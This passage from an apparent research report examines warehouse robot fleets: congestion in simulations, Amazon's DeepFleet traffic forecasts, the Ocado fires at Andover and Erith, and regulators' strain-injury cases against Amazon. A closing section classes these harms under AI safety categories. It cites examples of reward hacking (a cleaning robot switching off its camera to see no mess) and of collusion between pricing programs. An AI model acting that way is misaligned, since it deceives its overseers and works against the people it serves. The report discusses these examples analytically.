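|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 64% | 74 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| 800 | 73% | 178 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| 900 | 82% | 435 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 92% | 893 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 5.6 |

When little computation was available, 1,000 robots completed only about an eighth as many tasks as 700 did. In a separate run, 400 robots completed 9.2 tasks per step, almost as many as 700 did.

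Choe suspects that the collapse happens because competition for cells links robots together. If robots A and B both need one cell, and B and C both need another, the software has to settle all three moves together. Groups linked this way averaged about 50 robots in the 700-robot fleet and 315 in the 800-robot fleet. The software ran out of calculation rounds before settling such large groups, so robots chose incompatible moves and the simulator cancelled them. The extra computing recovered some of the loss, which supports this explanation. Online GGO lost only 30% of its throughput over the same range, so the routing method, as well as the density, contributed a lot to the sudden drop.

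Planning further ahead also helped. With 400 robots, software that planned only one move ahead often sent robots into a narrow passage from both ends, and 12.3% of the robots leaving a passage had turned back. When the software planned four moves ahead, that share fell to 7.1% and throughput rose by 9%. Traffic through a passage tended to settle into one direction, although nobody had programmed a one-way rule.

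Other recent tests found similar declines. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) used layouts from Amazon and Symbotic, a maker of warehouse robots. On the Symbotic layout, one of the strongest planners performed significantly worse as density increased. *CARVS* (2026) simulated far smaller fleets in warehouses that robots share with people. With 100 robots, one planner completed only two tasks because it missed its deadline at almost every step, and in that simulation all the robots stand still whenever the planner misses a deadline. Slow software can therefore stop a fleet even when the aisles are clear.

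All of these results come from simulations, except those from the small laboratory robots, and operators can choose a fleet size that works. Amazon describes its floors as having far fewer robots than locations, so on average they are well below 64% full. But a mostly empty floor can still have a packed queue outside one station. No operator has published a curve of throughput against density for a working warehouse.

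### Amazon's DeepFleet forecasts

Amazon has published more about predicting robot traffic than about the traffic itself. In 2025 it announced DeepFleet, AI software trained on the movements of robots in its warehouses. Amazon's paper on the software, *DeepFleet* (2025), names congestion, deadlocks and "traffic waves" as effects of interactions among hundreds of robots. Storage areas leave robots limited room to move on floors with pods, and jams can form on sorting floors when many parcels must suddenly go to the same chute.

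A trained model can estimate this traffic more quickly than an exact simulation because it doesn't have to work out every robot's path. Although Amazon knows what software its robots run, simulating a couple of thousand of them faster than real time would take too much computing, according to Amazon Science.

The researchers built four models and tested them on seven days of data from seven floors that they had left out of training. From each starting point, a model predicted the next 60 seconds. One measure of success was how far the predicted paths were from the real ones, after the researchers aligned them in time. Another was how well the model predicted delay, which they defined as:

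delay = (actual travel time − travel time if robots could pass through each other) ÷ actual travel time

If a set of trips took 100 seconds but would have taken 80 without interference, the delay is 20%. The best result had an error of 3.4%, which here would mean predicting a delay of about 19.3% or 20.7%.

| Model | What it works from | Average position error | Error in predicted delay |
|---|---|---|---|
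| Robot-centric | Each robot's nearest neighbors, cells and objects | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Graph-floor | The floor as a network of linked cells | 10.8 m | 14.2% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot plus the whole floor | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | The floor as a picture with one pixel per cell | 25.0 m | 186.6% |

The best model's predictions of a robot's path were off by almost nine meters on average, but its estimate of total delay was close. That may be accurate enough to spot a jam in advance, though it would not be accurate enough to keep two robots apart.

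The forecasts can't show collisions, because the best model's simulation makes a robot wait if its predicted move would take it into a cell that another has reserved. *DeepFleet* gives no figures for throughput, deadlocks or the actual level of delay. The researchers must have known the actual delay on all seven floors to calculate the errors, but they published only the errors. A 3.4% error shows that the forecast was good, but not whether robots lost 2% or 40% of their time to traffic.

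The paper also does not test whether better forecasts lead to better routes. Amazon said in its announcement that DeepFleet would improve the fleet's travel time by 10%, but did not explain how it arrived at the number. Amazon Science later described a 10% gain in "the efficiency of our robot deployments", which is a different measure, again without giving a baseline. The Amazon Science article describes assigning tasks to robots both as something DeepFleet can already help with and as a longer-term goal. A 10% improvement is plausible, since better coordination made a difference of that size in Choe's simulations, but Amazon has not published evidence for it.

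Amazon might use shorter trips to run fewer robots, or to bring pods to the pickers sooner, which would shorten the pickers' pauses. The paper has no data on how fast people work.

### Andover: one robot burns, then the building

Ocado's warehouse in Andover, in the south of England, had two storage grids, each about 120 meters long, 80 wide and 6 high. More than 1,000 robots drove across the top of the grids, roughly one for every 19 square meters. The grids had no aisles like those in an ordinary warehouse, and nobody was meant to go inside them.

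The most reliable account of the fire is Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019), whose review team had Ocado's camera footage. At 1:41 a.m. on February 5, 2019, electricity arced while a robot was charging. BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* adds that the fault was in the charging unit and set fire to the plastic lid on top of the robot. The air-sampling smoke detection system failed to detect the fire. An engineer noticed it at 2:15, after it had burned for 34 minutes.

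Ocado's staff first tried to put the fire out themselves instead of calling the fire service. The sprinklers came on at 2:26. Staff turned them off for five minutes, then realized that the fire was still burning, turned them back on and called the emergency number. By then, about an hour had passed since the fire started and about half an hour since the engineer saw the flames. The authority found that the fire grew significantly while the sprinklers were off.

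By the time crews arrived, the fire was deep inside the grid, where they couldn't reach it. They tried hoses, foam and ultra-high-pressure water lances. The Times' *Ocado robots at Andover warehouse ‘hampered’ firefighters* reported that some firefighters said robots kept moving around the grid while they worked. This isn't in the authority's two public reports, so it is uncertain, but it raises the question of whether firefighters can stop a fleet.

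The fire also threatened people outside the building because its refrigeration system used ammonia, which is toxic. FIRE Magazine's *Robot wars* describes a three-ton container of it on the roof. BBC News reported that the emergency services feared it would explode, so they set up a 500-meter exclusion zone and evacuated about 100 residents. At the peak, more than 300 firefighters were on the site. The fire service declared a major incident twice and handed the site back on February 8. The building was a total loss. According to BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*, Ocado put the cost at £100 million and planned to cut 400 jobs.

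In its *Presentation* (2019), a second report two months after the first, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority found it "difficult to envisage how this loss could have been prevented." But it mainly analysed what firefighters did after they were called. The first report gives good reason to think that earlier detection, a prompt call and working sprinklers would have improved the odds of saving the building, though nobody can separate the effect of the five minutes without water from that of the 34 minutes before anyone noticed the fire. The authority was also judging the performance of its own service, which, according to FIRE Magazine, had visited the warehouse when it was built and raised concerns about fighting a fire there.

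A single charging fault started this fire. Routing played no part, and the same fault could have occurred in a fleet of one. The fire did so much harm because the burning robot stood on a dense structure full of combustible material, which it shared with all the other robots and all the stock. The dense packing saves space and shortens the robots' trips, but it also left no gap to stop the flames and no way in for firefighters. Testing each robot for collisions, or the whole fleet for deadlocks, would not have revealed this risk.

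### Erith: three robots collide

On July 16, 2021, a fire broke out at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, southeast London. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that the brigade was called at 12:42 p.m. and that about 800 staff were already outside when crews arrived. The brigade sent 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters, who brought the fire under control at 2:17 the next morning. Nobody was reported hurt.

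Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to a collision between three robots on the grid and puts the damage at less than 1% of the grid. *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* (Bateman, 2021) reported that the company canceled some customers' orders. Part of the site was working again by July 18, and the robots' first orders went out the following week.

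The statement doesn't explain why the robots collided or how that caused a fire. Ocado's clearance system is supposed to keep robots apart even when one breaks down. The software may have cleared two robots for the same square, or a robot may have failed to stop where it should. A small mechanical fault could also have been enough. Ocado staff told TechInformed that the robots pass 5 millimeters apart at a combined speed of 4 meters per second. At that distance, a robot slightly out of position could hit another even if the software had routed both correctly.

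If the software gave out conflicting clearances, every robot may have been working properly, and the fault lay in their coordination. The Erith fire would then be a joint side effect, a harm that several agents cause together but none causes alone. If a wheel broke, the collision began with a fault in one robot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 126* lists Ocado as having deployed an AI system that harmed the company itself. The entry draws on press reports, which don't establish that any AI system made a mistake. The fire brigade was still investigating the cause when it published its account.

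### What Ocado changed between the fires

After the Andover fire, Ocado removed the plastic lids from its robots, fitted the robots with heat sensors and installed more smoke detectors close to where a fire might start. These changes address the material that caught fire and the half hour in which nobody noticed the fire. Ocado also says many of the measures that contained the Erith fire came from its 2019 safety review, but it doesn't list them.

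The Andover fire destroyed the building, while the Erith fire affected less than 1% of the grid, which suggests that the changes helped. But two fires are a small sample, and these differed in other ways. Andover burned in the middle of the night, and its staff delayed the call and turned off the sprinklers. Erith burned at midday with hundreds of people on site, and Ocado says the staff followed the correct procedures. Better sensors, better training and the time of day could each explain some of the difference. The Erith fire still took half a day to control because it was also deep-seated.

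None of the changes Ocado has described would stop robots from colliding. In a statement ten days after the Erith fire, Ocado promised to restore normal service but named no change to the robots, their spacing or their routing software. It may have made such changes later without announcing them.

Detailed public accounts of later fleet fires or long stoppages are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that fleets have become safer, because there may be no record outside the company of a small fire that staff put out themselves or a deadlock that stops a floor for an hour.

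### What operators publish and what they keep

Ocado Group advertises that its robots can bring up to 1,200 bins an hour to a single station. It also says it can spot likely faults before they occur and replace a robot with little downtime. Ingenia's article reports that unexpected breakdowns are rare, but gives no number. Amazon publishes the size of its fleet, its forecast errors and the 10% improvement.

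The missing figures are those an engineer would need to judge reliability: collisions, emergency stops and deadlocks per robot-hour, how long each stoppage lasted, and how often a technician had to go onto the floor. Operators almost certainly have much of this data. Ocado collects about a gigabyte from each robot every day, or around a terabyte from a fleet the size of Andover's, and uses it to find machines that are about to fail. Amazon Science mentions "literally billions of hours" of robot navigation data.

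Companies have reasons to keep these numbers private. A rival could use them to learn how densely a fleet can run, and a high stoppage rate might put off a customer even if the other supplier had not published one. Commercial interests also affect what public bodies disclose. The Hampshire authority acknowledged that it had weighed Ocado's commercial interests against the public interest before publishing the cause of the Andover fire. It also acknowledged that publication could affect its future relations with other companies.

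The public knows so much about the Andover fire because the fire service spent months reviewing it, with £164,000 approved for the work. A collision that only damages two robots doesn't get that kind of review, and OSHA's injury forms don't cover it. Amazon could publish the actual delays on the seven floors in *DeepFleet* without revealing its routing methods, and Ocado could explain why three robots collided on one part of its grid.

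## What did regulators find, and how much of it survived challenge?

Federal and state inspectors cited Amazon for exposing workers to strain injuries at more than a dozen US sites, but few of the citations survived. OSHA withdrew its citations at nine of ten sites in a settlement, and a judge in Washington state dismissed all four citations that went to trial there. The inspectors mostly blamed heavy lifting, repetition and pace rather than robots. A New York law now lists a rapid pace as a risk factor, and in November 2026 the state began investigating an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island.

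### Why strain charges are hard to prove

OSHA has no specific rule on strain injuries, as it does on missing guardrails. It issued one in 2000, but Congress repealed it, and the agency may not issue another that is substantially the same, as Bloomberg Government's *New York Offers Model on Amazon Warehouse Safety if Law Survives* (2025) explains. No federal rule therefore limits how often or how fast a worker may repeat a movement. There is also no federal rule specifically for robot fleets.

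OSHA relies instead on the general duty clause, a provision of the 1970 Occupational Safety and Health Act that applies to hazards no specific rule covers. To prove a violation, OSHA has to show that workers were exposed to a hazard, that the employer or its industry recognized it, and that it was causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. It also has to show that the employer had a feasible way to remove or materially reduce the hazard.

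Suppose an inspector thinks that 266 picks an hour is too fast. If a rule capped picking at 240, she would only have to count picks to prove a violation. Under the general duty clause, she has to show that the pace itself injures people, that Amazon or its industry knew this, and that a lower target would be workable and would prevent a meaningful share of the injuries. Amazon's own analysts disagreed about whether the pace injures people in the dispute over Project Soteria.

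In a 1997 case against the food company Pepperidge Farm, OSHA lost its charges over repetitive work because it had not proved that further remedies were feasible. The federal commission that hears appeals against OSHA citations accepted that repetitive work could be a recognized hazard, and it upheld charges over heavy lifting.

### OSHA's cases against ten sites

OSHA started inspecting Amazon warehouses on July 18, 2022, after referrals from the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal safety inspections at six Amazon warehouse facilities*. The citations in that announcement were for failing to record injuries properly at six warehouses in five states.

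In January 2023, OSHA issued ergonomic citations at warehouses in Deltona, Florida; Waukegan, Illinois; and New Windsor, New York. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal safety inspections at three Amazon warehouse facilities find company exposed workers* described the investigation as the "largest enforcement effort on ergonomics." The announcement also mentioned "struck-by" hazards, an official term for objects hitting people, which can include falling boxes as well as moving vehicles.

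Officials stressed pace. WorkCompCentral's *OSHA Hits Amazon With Sweep of Inspections, Citations* quoted Doug Parker, then the head of OSHA, as saying Amazon had created processes "designed for speed". Mid Hudson News' *OSHA inspection at New Windsor Amazon warehouse finds workers exposed to injury* (2023) reported that inspectors there found workers under immense pressure to meet quotas, who also had to pull full carts and loaded pallets by hand. Inspectors also suspected that some injuries had gone unreported because the on-site clinic didn't have the right staff.

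OSHA proposed fines of just over $60,000 for the three sites, according to BTPM (2023). Amazon rejected the findings and said it would appeal. In February 2023, OSHA cited three more warehouses, in Colorado, Idaho and New York, according to a letter from the Senate HELP Committee. That August, OSHA cited a fulfillment center in Logan Township, New Jersey, after a complaint (OSHA, *Federal inspectors again find ergonomic hazards, inadequate medical care*, 2023). By the time of the settlement, OSHA had 11 charges pending at ten sites, with proposed fines of $169,644.

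### One charge left, about televisions

Amazon and the Labor Department settled all ten cases in December 2024. Under OSHA's *Corporate-Wide Stipulation and Settlement Agreement* (2024), the agency withdrew ten charges at nine sites. It kept the charge at Waukegan but rewrote it.

The rewritten charge concerns people who sort televisions on the shipping dock. Amazon had policies for moving heavy items by tilting, pushing and sliding them instead of lifting them, using a pallet jack, or lifting in a team. OSHA alleged that Amazon had not done enough to put those policies into practice, and that this increased the risk of low back strain. OSHA cited manual lifting as the cause, and the charge doesn't mention pace or robots.

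This was probably one of the easier charges to prove. Amazon's own policies were evidence that it recognized the hazard and had a feasible way to reduce it, so OSHA mainly had to show that people on the dock weren't following those policies.

The fine for the Waukegan charge rose from $15,625 to $145,000, even though OSHA classified the violation as "low gravity". Amazon therefore paid about 85% of what OSHA had originally proposed for all 11 charges. The company put its safety spending for 2024 at $750 million, more than 5,000 times the fine.

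The company-wide duties could matter more than the money. They cover Amazon's warehouses (including robotic fulfillment centers), sortation centers and delivery stations wherever federal OSHA enforces the rules. Each site must have a trained ergonomics lead, who may cover several sites, and a written assessment of its strain risks, updated every year. Amazon must also train new employees in ergonomics, keep a central team of certified ergonomists, test new equipment, and meet with OSHA twice a year to discuss trends in strain injuries.

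Most of these clauses use the words "shall continue", because Amazon already had such a program. The settlement turned existing practice into a commitment that OSHA could check by entering the ten cited sites without a warrant. None of the duties caps pick rates or requires longer breaks. Amazon could reduce the pace of work to control a risk, but it can choose other methods.

Robots appear in the agreement only as a remedy. Amazon cites its investment in robotics, including more than 750,000 robots by November 2023, as a way to reduce repetitive tasks and the moving of heavy materials. The agreement gives the building type for five of the ten cited sites, and none is a robotic fulfillment center. Two are traditional centers for goods that don't go through the sorting system, one is a sortation center, another is a delivery station, and the Waukegan site handles extra-large items. At least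 half of the federal cases therefore have little bearing on whether goods-to-person stations cause strain.

### Complaints by email

The settlement also changed how OSHA responds to new complaints about strain at Amazon. If a picker complains that fast, repetitive work is hurting her shoulder, OSHA first emails the company. Amazon then has two weeks to describe the site's ergonomics program and any measures it has taken or plans to take. If OSHA is satisfied that Amazon has addressed the hazard, it doesn't inspect the site or issue a citation.

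OSHA can still inspect if it has a reasonable basis to think further measures are feasible and would materially reduce the risk. It can also skip the email procedure in serious cases, such as a hospitalization or imminent danger. But the agreement makes explicit that once Amazon has taken steps that materially reduce a risk, OSHA has to prove that additional steps would reduce it further. If Amazon installed adjustable workstations, for example, OSHA would have to show that a slower pace would help people who already had them.

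Under this procedure, strain complaints will probably lead to fewer inspections, so a fall in ergonomic citations at Amazon after 2024 would be poor evidence that the work had become safer.

The agreement runs for two years from the date both sides signed. OSHA signed on December 18, 2024, so the term ends around December 18, 2026, unless the parties have extended it for a third year, which either would have had to request by about mid-October. Federal enforcement may not become stricter afterwards. Eric Conn, a workplace safety lawyer, told Bloomberg Government in January 2025 that he expected states to act on ergonomics because the new Trump administration was unlikely to.

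### What a withdrawn citation leaves open

In one case, OSHA alleged that clinic staff did not properly refer injured employees to outside doctors, but it later withdrew the citation. Amazon says it believed the citation had no merit and that the withdrawal was consistent with that view.

Agencies sometimes drop charges because they are weak, but they also give up strong ones to avoid years of litigation or to win commitments that a court might not order. In the settlement, Amazon admitted none of the allegations, and the Labor Department kept its view of how the general duty clause applies to the company. No judge weighed the evidence on the ten withdrawn charges, so their withdrawal doesn't establish whether the hazards existed.

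Amazon changed the work at several sites. It told OSHA that at the New York delivery station it had started using the highest shelves less, put step platforms in the aisles and rotated people between jobs. At a Colorado sortation center, it installed a conveyor system so employees carried fewer packages across the dock. These measures address the reaching and carrying that cause strain. They suggest Amazon saw some risk in the tasks, though a company may also make improvements to help settle a case.

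### Washington's citations go to trial

Washington runs its own workplace safety program, so the federal settlement didn't resolve its cases. The state's Department of Labor & Industries challenged Amazon's pace of work more directly and lost.

The four citations that went to trial covered warehouses in Kent and DuPont and a Sumner delivery station that later shut down, according to The Columbian's *Amazon forced drivers to work at dangerously fast pace, WA regulator says*. DuPont is the site of BFI3, where the injury rate in 2019 was far above Amazon's average. The Kent center uses shelf-carrying robots. In a 2022 legal filing, *Department's Opposition to Motion to Stay Abatement*, the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries blamed "the pace of work expected of Amazon employees" and an almost total lack of engineering and administrative controls. Engineering controls are changes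 to equipment, such as adjustable tables, and administrative controls are changes to how people work, such as job rotation. The department did not present either warehouse's case as a problem with robots.

In March 2022, the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries classed the Kent violation as willful. It argued in *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* that Amazon already knew of the hazard from citations at other Washington sites and had not made the necessary changes. The department added that Amazon had consistently denied that pace and injury rates were linked.

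Judge Stephen Pfeifer of the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals ruled for Amazon in July 2024 after a yearlong hearing. Amazon gave the first public account of the decision, because the board had to remove confidential material before releasing it. The company told Insurance Journal that the judge had found insufficient evidence that its pace of work was hazardous.

Washington Retail's *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024), a retail trade group's summary of the judge's reasons, reports that he found Amazon's safety programs robust, the department's evidence unpersuasive, and no substantial link between the high injury rates and specific jobs at the warehouses. The group represents employers, but its summary is consistent with Amazon's account and with the outcome.

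Because the injuries aren't linked to specific jobs, the case about pace has a serious gap. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 workers, 400 of them pickers, and 100 injuries in a year. If pickers have 60 of the injuries, their rate is 15 per 100 workers, compared with 6.7 for everyone else. If they have 40, both groups have a rate of 10. The overall rate is 10 per 100 either way, so it can't show whether picking is the problem. Even a high rate among pickers wouldn't show whether speed, posture or the weight of the goods was responsible.

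A small effect of pace would also be hard to prove at one building. Elderwand's estimate implies 3% to 4% added risk, which would mean three or four more injuries a year at a site with 100 strain injuries, but chance alone could easily change that total by ten from one year to the next. Amazon has hundreds of sites, so the same effect could injure many people across the company without being detectable at any one site.

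### How far the Washington ruling goes

The department asked the full board to review the decision. HR Grapevine (2024) reported that the department cited what it called an unprecedented number of injuries and argued that Amazon was putting too much responsibility on workers. The board declined in October 2024. The department then announced an appeal to a state superior court, so the board's order may not have settled the case.

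The ruling carries more weight than the federal withdrawals because a judge heard both sides' evidence. But a regulator has to prove its case, so Amazon could win without proving that its warehouses were safe. Amazon's phrase "insufficient evidence" is consistent with the regulator simply having failed to prove its case. Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024), however, described the board's order more strongly, as a finding that Amazon had not created a dangerous environment or put workers at increased risk.

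Even on the stronger reading, the ruling applies only to three buildings and the evidence the department presented about them, so it can't settle whether a faster pace raises the risk of strain across Amazon's network. The Senate HELP Committee's main report on Soteria and Elderwand came out two months after the board's order.

In one of its other cases, the department cited Amazon over delivery drivers in Sumner, saying that the pace left them too little time to lift properly or accept help with loading their vans. OSHA also alleged unsafe lifting at Waukegan, but it blamed Amazon's failure to put its lifting policies into practice. Washington argued that the pace made such policies impractical to follow. If Washington is right, more training won't help much, because drivers who know how to lift safely still won't have time to do it. Amazon appealed the Sumner citation too.

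### Laws on quotas

Several states have passed work quota laws that regulators can enforce without proving that a given speed injures people. Washington's law is typical in that it requires warehouses to tell workers their quotas. The law also requires quotas to leave time for breaks, restroom trips, and fetching tools and safety equipment, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Another Amazon fulfillment center cited for unsafe conditions*. California, New York and Minnesota have also passed warehouse worker protection laws, and Oregon limits the use of quotas.

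Those requirements don't specify a safe speed. A picker with a target of 350 items an hour could take her full breaks and still spend the rest of the shift well above the Elderwand limit. However, the time allowances do stop an employer from counting a restroom trip as slow work.

California fined Amazon nearly $6 million for failing to give workers required notices about their quotas, as KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety* reported. That is about 40 times what Amazon paid to settle the federal ergonomic cases. A missing notice is much easier to prove than a hazardous pace. But giving workers notice of a quota doesn't prevent injuries unless it helps them or a regulator challenge the quota.

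### New York's law names pace

New York went further than disclosure with the Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 21, 2024, three days after OSHA signed its settlement with Amazon, and it took effect on June 1, 2025. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state, according to Littler's *New York Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act Approved*.

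The law requires employers to evaluate jobs for risk factors likely to cause musculoskeletal disorders, including "rapid pace" and "repetitive motions". The evaluation must also establish whether workers exposed to these risks can be disciplined over quotas. Employers must correct any risk it identifies in a timely manner, or reduce the risk as far as feasible if they can't eliminate it. The law, as reproduced by FindLaw in its January 2026 form, sets no maximum pick rate. It requires employers to consider slower work, extra breaks and job rotation, but not to adopt any of them.

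The text could apply when a company installs robots, although the word doesn't appear in it. An employer has 30 days to do a new analysis after introducing a job or process that could increase the risk of strain. A warehouse that moved its pickers from the aisles to goods-to-person stations would almost certainly fall under this rule. A warehouse that kept the same stations but set its fleet software to bring pods faster might too, if the state treats that as a change of process.

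Legislators weakened one part of the law before it took effect. The original version, published as New York State Senate's *Injury reduction program*, required a qualified ergonomist to carry out the evaluations and the state to set up a certification process. The amended law allows any "competent person" to do the evaluations. A board-certified ergonomist has to review the result only if a workers' committee has a material concern about the findings and requests a review in writing.

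New York's law changes what a regulator needs to prove. Under the general duty clause, OSHA itself must establish the hazard and a workable remedy. In New York, the employer must look for hazards and record them, so the state can bring a case if the evaluation is missing or the employer ignores its own findings. But an employer might evaluate a fast job and conclude that the pace is fine. The state would then have to challenge that conclusion and would face many of the difficulties that Washington did.

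A court could also strike the law down. New York relies on federal OSHA for private workplaces, and an employer could argue that federal authority preempts a state rule. Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government disagreed. Michael Duff, a law professor at St. Louis University, thought New York was free to act because OSHA has no ergonomics standard. Charles Palmer, a workplace safety attorney, thought OSHA was already regulating the subject, as shown by the Amazon settlement. If Palmer is right, the settlement could help defeat the state law, even though the settlement doesn't limit the pace of work and the law at least requires employers to consider a limit.

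### The investigation on Staten Island

On October 6, 2026, a coalition of labor, worker advocacy and community groups wrote to New York's labor department demanding an investigation of Amazon, according to the Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026). In early November, the department began investigating Amazon's practices at JFK8, a Staten Island warehouse with about 6,000 workers.

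The fullest account is *After Injuries, Amazon Union Members Win a State Investigation into Their Warehouse*, an article Open Society Foundations published on December 2, 2026. The foundation supports the union's campaign, so the article gives one side's case. In it, workers say that Amazon has sidestepped the state's 2022 quota law and ignored the injury law. One of them, Wajdy Bzezi, kept hitting his hand on a metal shelf as he grabbed items from it. In 2024 he woke up unable to open the hand. A doctor diagnosed trigger finger, a tendon condition that locks the fingers in place, and Bzezi was out of work for nearly a year and a half.

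His injury came before the injury law took effect, so it can't be a violation of that law. But an evaluation should now identify the hazard, because the listed risk factors include repetition and contact stress, which is pressure from a hard surface. He attributes the injury to the shelf and the repeated reaching, so an employer could pad the shelf's edge or change its height, as well as slow the work.

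The state has not announced any findings. It can most easily check whether Amazon has written evaluations of the jobs at JFK8, since the law entitles workers to a copy within one business day of asking. If the evaluations exist, investigators can also check whether they cover the pace of work and whether Amazon corrected the risks they identified.

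## How well do the recorded harms fit the categories of AI safety research?

Strain injuries come closest to what AI safety researchers call a side effect, although they were hardly unforeseen, since Amazon's own teams had studied them. Traffic jams among robots fit a newer category, miscoordination. The Andover fire fits none of the categories, and there is too little public evidence on the Erith collision to classify it with confidence.

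### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five research problems about accidents, which it defines as harm that a system's designers neither intended nor expected. It illustrates each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

Negative side effects and reward hacking both come from writing down the wrong objective. A cleaning robot that knocks over a vase in order to clean faster causes a negative side effect. In reward hacking, the robot earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. For example, if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can switch off its camera.

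Limited oversight, called scalable oversight in the paper, is a problem when a good evaluation takes too long to repeat often. The designer could judge the robot's work well by inspecting the office for hours, but can't do that every day. The robot therefore learns from a signal that is quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

A robot with the right objective can still do harm while it is learning or because of what it has learned. Unsafe exploration means trying something dangerous as an experiment, such as pushing a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Distributional shift is a change in conditions after training, which can make habits from one setting harmful in another, such as when a robot trained in an office starts cleaning a factory floor.

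Public records contain no clear case of unsafe exploration by a warehouse fleet. The robots follow planned routes instead of experimenting, and Amazon trained its DeepFleet models on records of past traffic.

### Seven properties of a side effect

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe side effects by seven properties, which the table applies to strain injuries at a picking station:

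| Property | Meaning | Strain injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | From mild effects to ones bad enough to suspend the system | Sometimes disabling, but no reason for a company to stop its fleet |
| Reversibility | Whether the agent or anyone else can undo the effect | Some heal and some don't |
| Avoidability | Whether the agent can do its task without the effect | Probably avoidable in part, perhaps at a cost in output |
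| Frequency | How often the effect occurs | Common across a company, very rare per pick |
| Stochasticity | Whether the effect always follows from certain conditions or only sometimes | Only sometimes |
| Observability | Whether the agent can detect the effect or its triggers | The software has data on scans but not on pain |
| Exclusivity | Whether the effect stops the agent from finishing its task | No, the orders still ship |

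A system can detect an effect without recognizing it as harmful. Saisubramanian and her colleagues give the example of a robot that can detect a scratch it made on a wall but has no information that anyone minds. Similarly, a picker with an injured shoulder may appear in warehouse software's productivity data only as a slow worker.

### When several robots cause the harm

Most research on side effects deals with a single agent. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) covers side effects that agents cause together, and its main example comes from a warehouse. One robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor bothers nobody, but several doing so at once block the corridor for people. The researchers assume that each robot causes little or no harm alone, that the robots start with no information about the joint harm,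 and that the harm doesn't stop them from finishing their tasks.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of failures and sorts them by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, even though the outcome could have been better for some and worse for none. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate but people want them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high.

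A warehouse fleet has one owner and one overall goal, so miscoordination is the relevant failure. *Institutional AI* (2026) calls it a "proper failure", which engineers can reduce with shared standards and better error handling. It argues that conflict and collusion are harder to fix because they can serve each agent's own interests. Hammond and colleagues mention automated warehouses only as highly controlled settings that avoid the most severe multi-agent risks. The public record supports this to the extent that it contains no case of robots colluding or working against each other.

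However, a fleet may not count as multiple agents. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's robots each make their own plans, while Amazon's and Ocado's fleets get their tasks and routes from central software. A bad plan from that software could equally be a mistake by a single agent that controls all the robots. The multi-agent label is most useful when the robots act on different information, for example because one has fallen behind schedule.

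### Sorting the recorded harms

| Harm | Closest category | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Strain injuries at picking stations | Side effect | Well for the software, less well for the company's decisions |
| Bear repellent release | Side effect | Well, if Amazon's later account is right |
| Worker crushed by a driverless forklift | Reward hacking, through an imperfect measure of safety | Partly |
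| Maintenance worker hit by a second vehicle | Miscoordination or changed conditions | Unclear, and a broken sensor is possible |
| Rack collapse after a truck changed modes | Changed conditions | Poorly |
| Andover fire | None | – |
| Erith collision | Miscoordination | Unclear, and a hardware fault is possible |
| Congestion and deadlocks | Miscoordination | Well |
| Injuries missing from the log | Reward hacking and limited oversight | Well, but people did it rather than software |

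The bear repellent is the nearest thing in these records to the vase, provided that a robot was carrying the can when it burst.

### Vehicles that struck people

The 2021 accident at the Missouri plastics plant involved two vehicles, but it was not a joint side effect as Rustagi and Saisubramanian define it, because the second vehicle could run into anyone in its path with or without the first. The injured man was standing there to repair the first vehicle, which had stalled. If he had been sweeping the same patch of floor, the second vehicle would presumably have hit him anyway.

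The right label depends on why the second vehicle kept coming. If its sensor had broken, this was an ordinary fault. If the control system had a record of the stall but still sent another vehicle down the same lane, it was miscoordination. If the designers had never planned for repairs in a live lane, it resembles failure under changed conditions. The resemblance is loose, though, because Amodei and colleagues describe systems that learn from data, and a vehicle on a set route may not have learned from data.

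The driverless forklift that killed a worker at the bottling plant is a different case, because its designers did try to protect people. Safety+Health's *FACEValue* describes sensors meant to detect workers as well as objects in the vehicle's path. But the forklift relied on a clear sensor field as a proxy for nobody being under the forks. Amodei and colleagues call this a partially observed goal and list it among the causes of reward hacking. The accident was not itself reward hacking, in which a robot finds such a flaw by searching for a higher score. The forklift was following a fixed rule, and the worker happened to be where the sensors did not detect him.

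The rack collapse in December 2020 happened while the truck was switching from manual to automated operation. Safety+Health explains that these trucks ran automatically in the aisles but needed drivers to get them there and back, so they switched modes on every trip. Because the switch was routine, the accident does not fit well in the category of failures under changed conditions. It points to a weakness in the handover between driver and machine, which has no category of its own.

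### Two fires and a traffic jam

The Andover fire began with an electrical arc, which isn't an error in an objective, in oversight or in learning. The fire could still count as a side effect of packing robots and groceries tightly together to save space and time, with too little thought for how firefighters would get in, although the designers had planned for fire. The Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority reports that the building had an air-sampling system to give early warning and sprinklers, designed by its insurers, to hold a fire in check until crews arrived.

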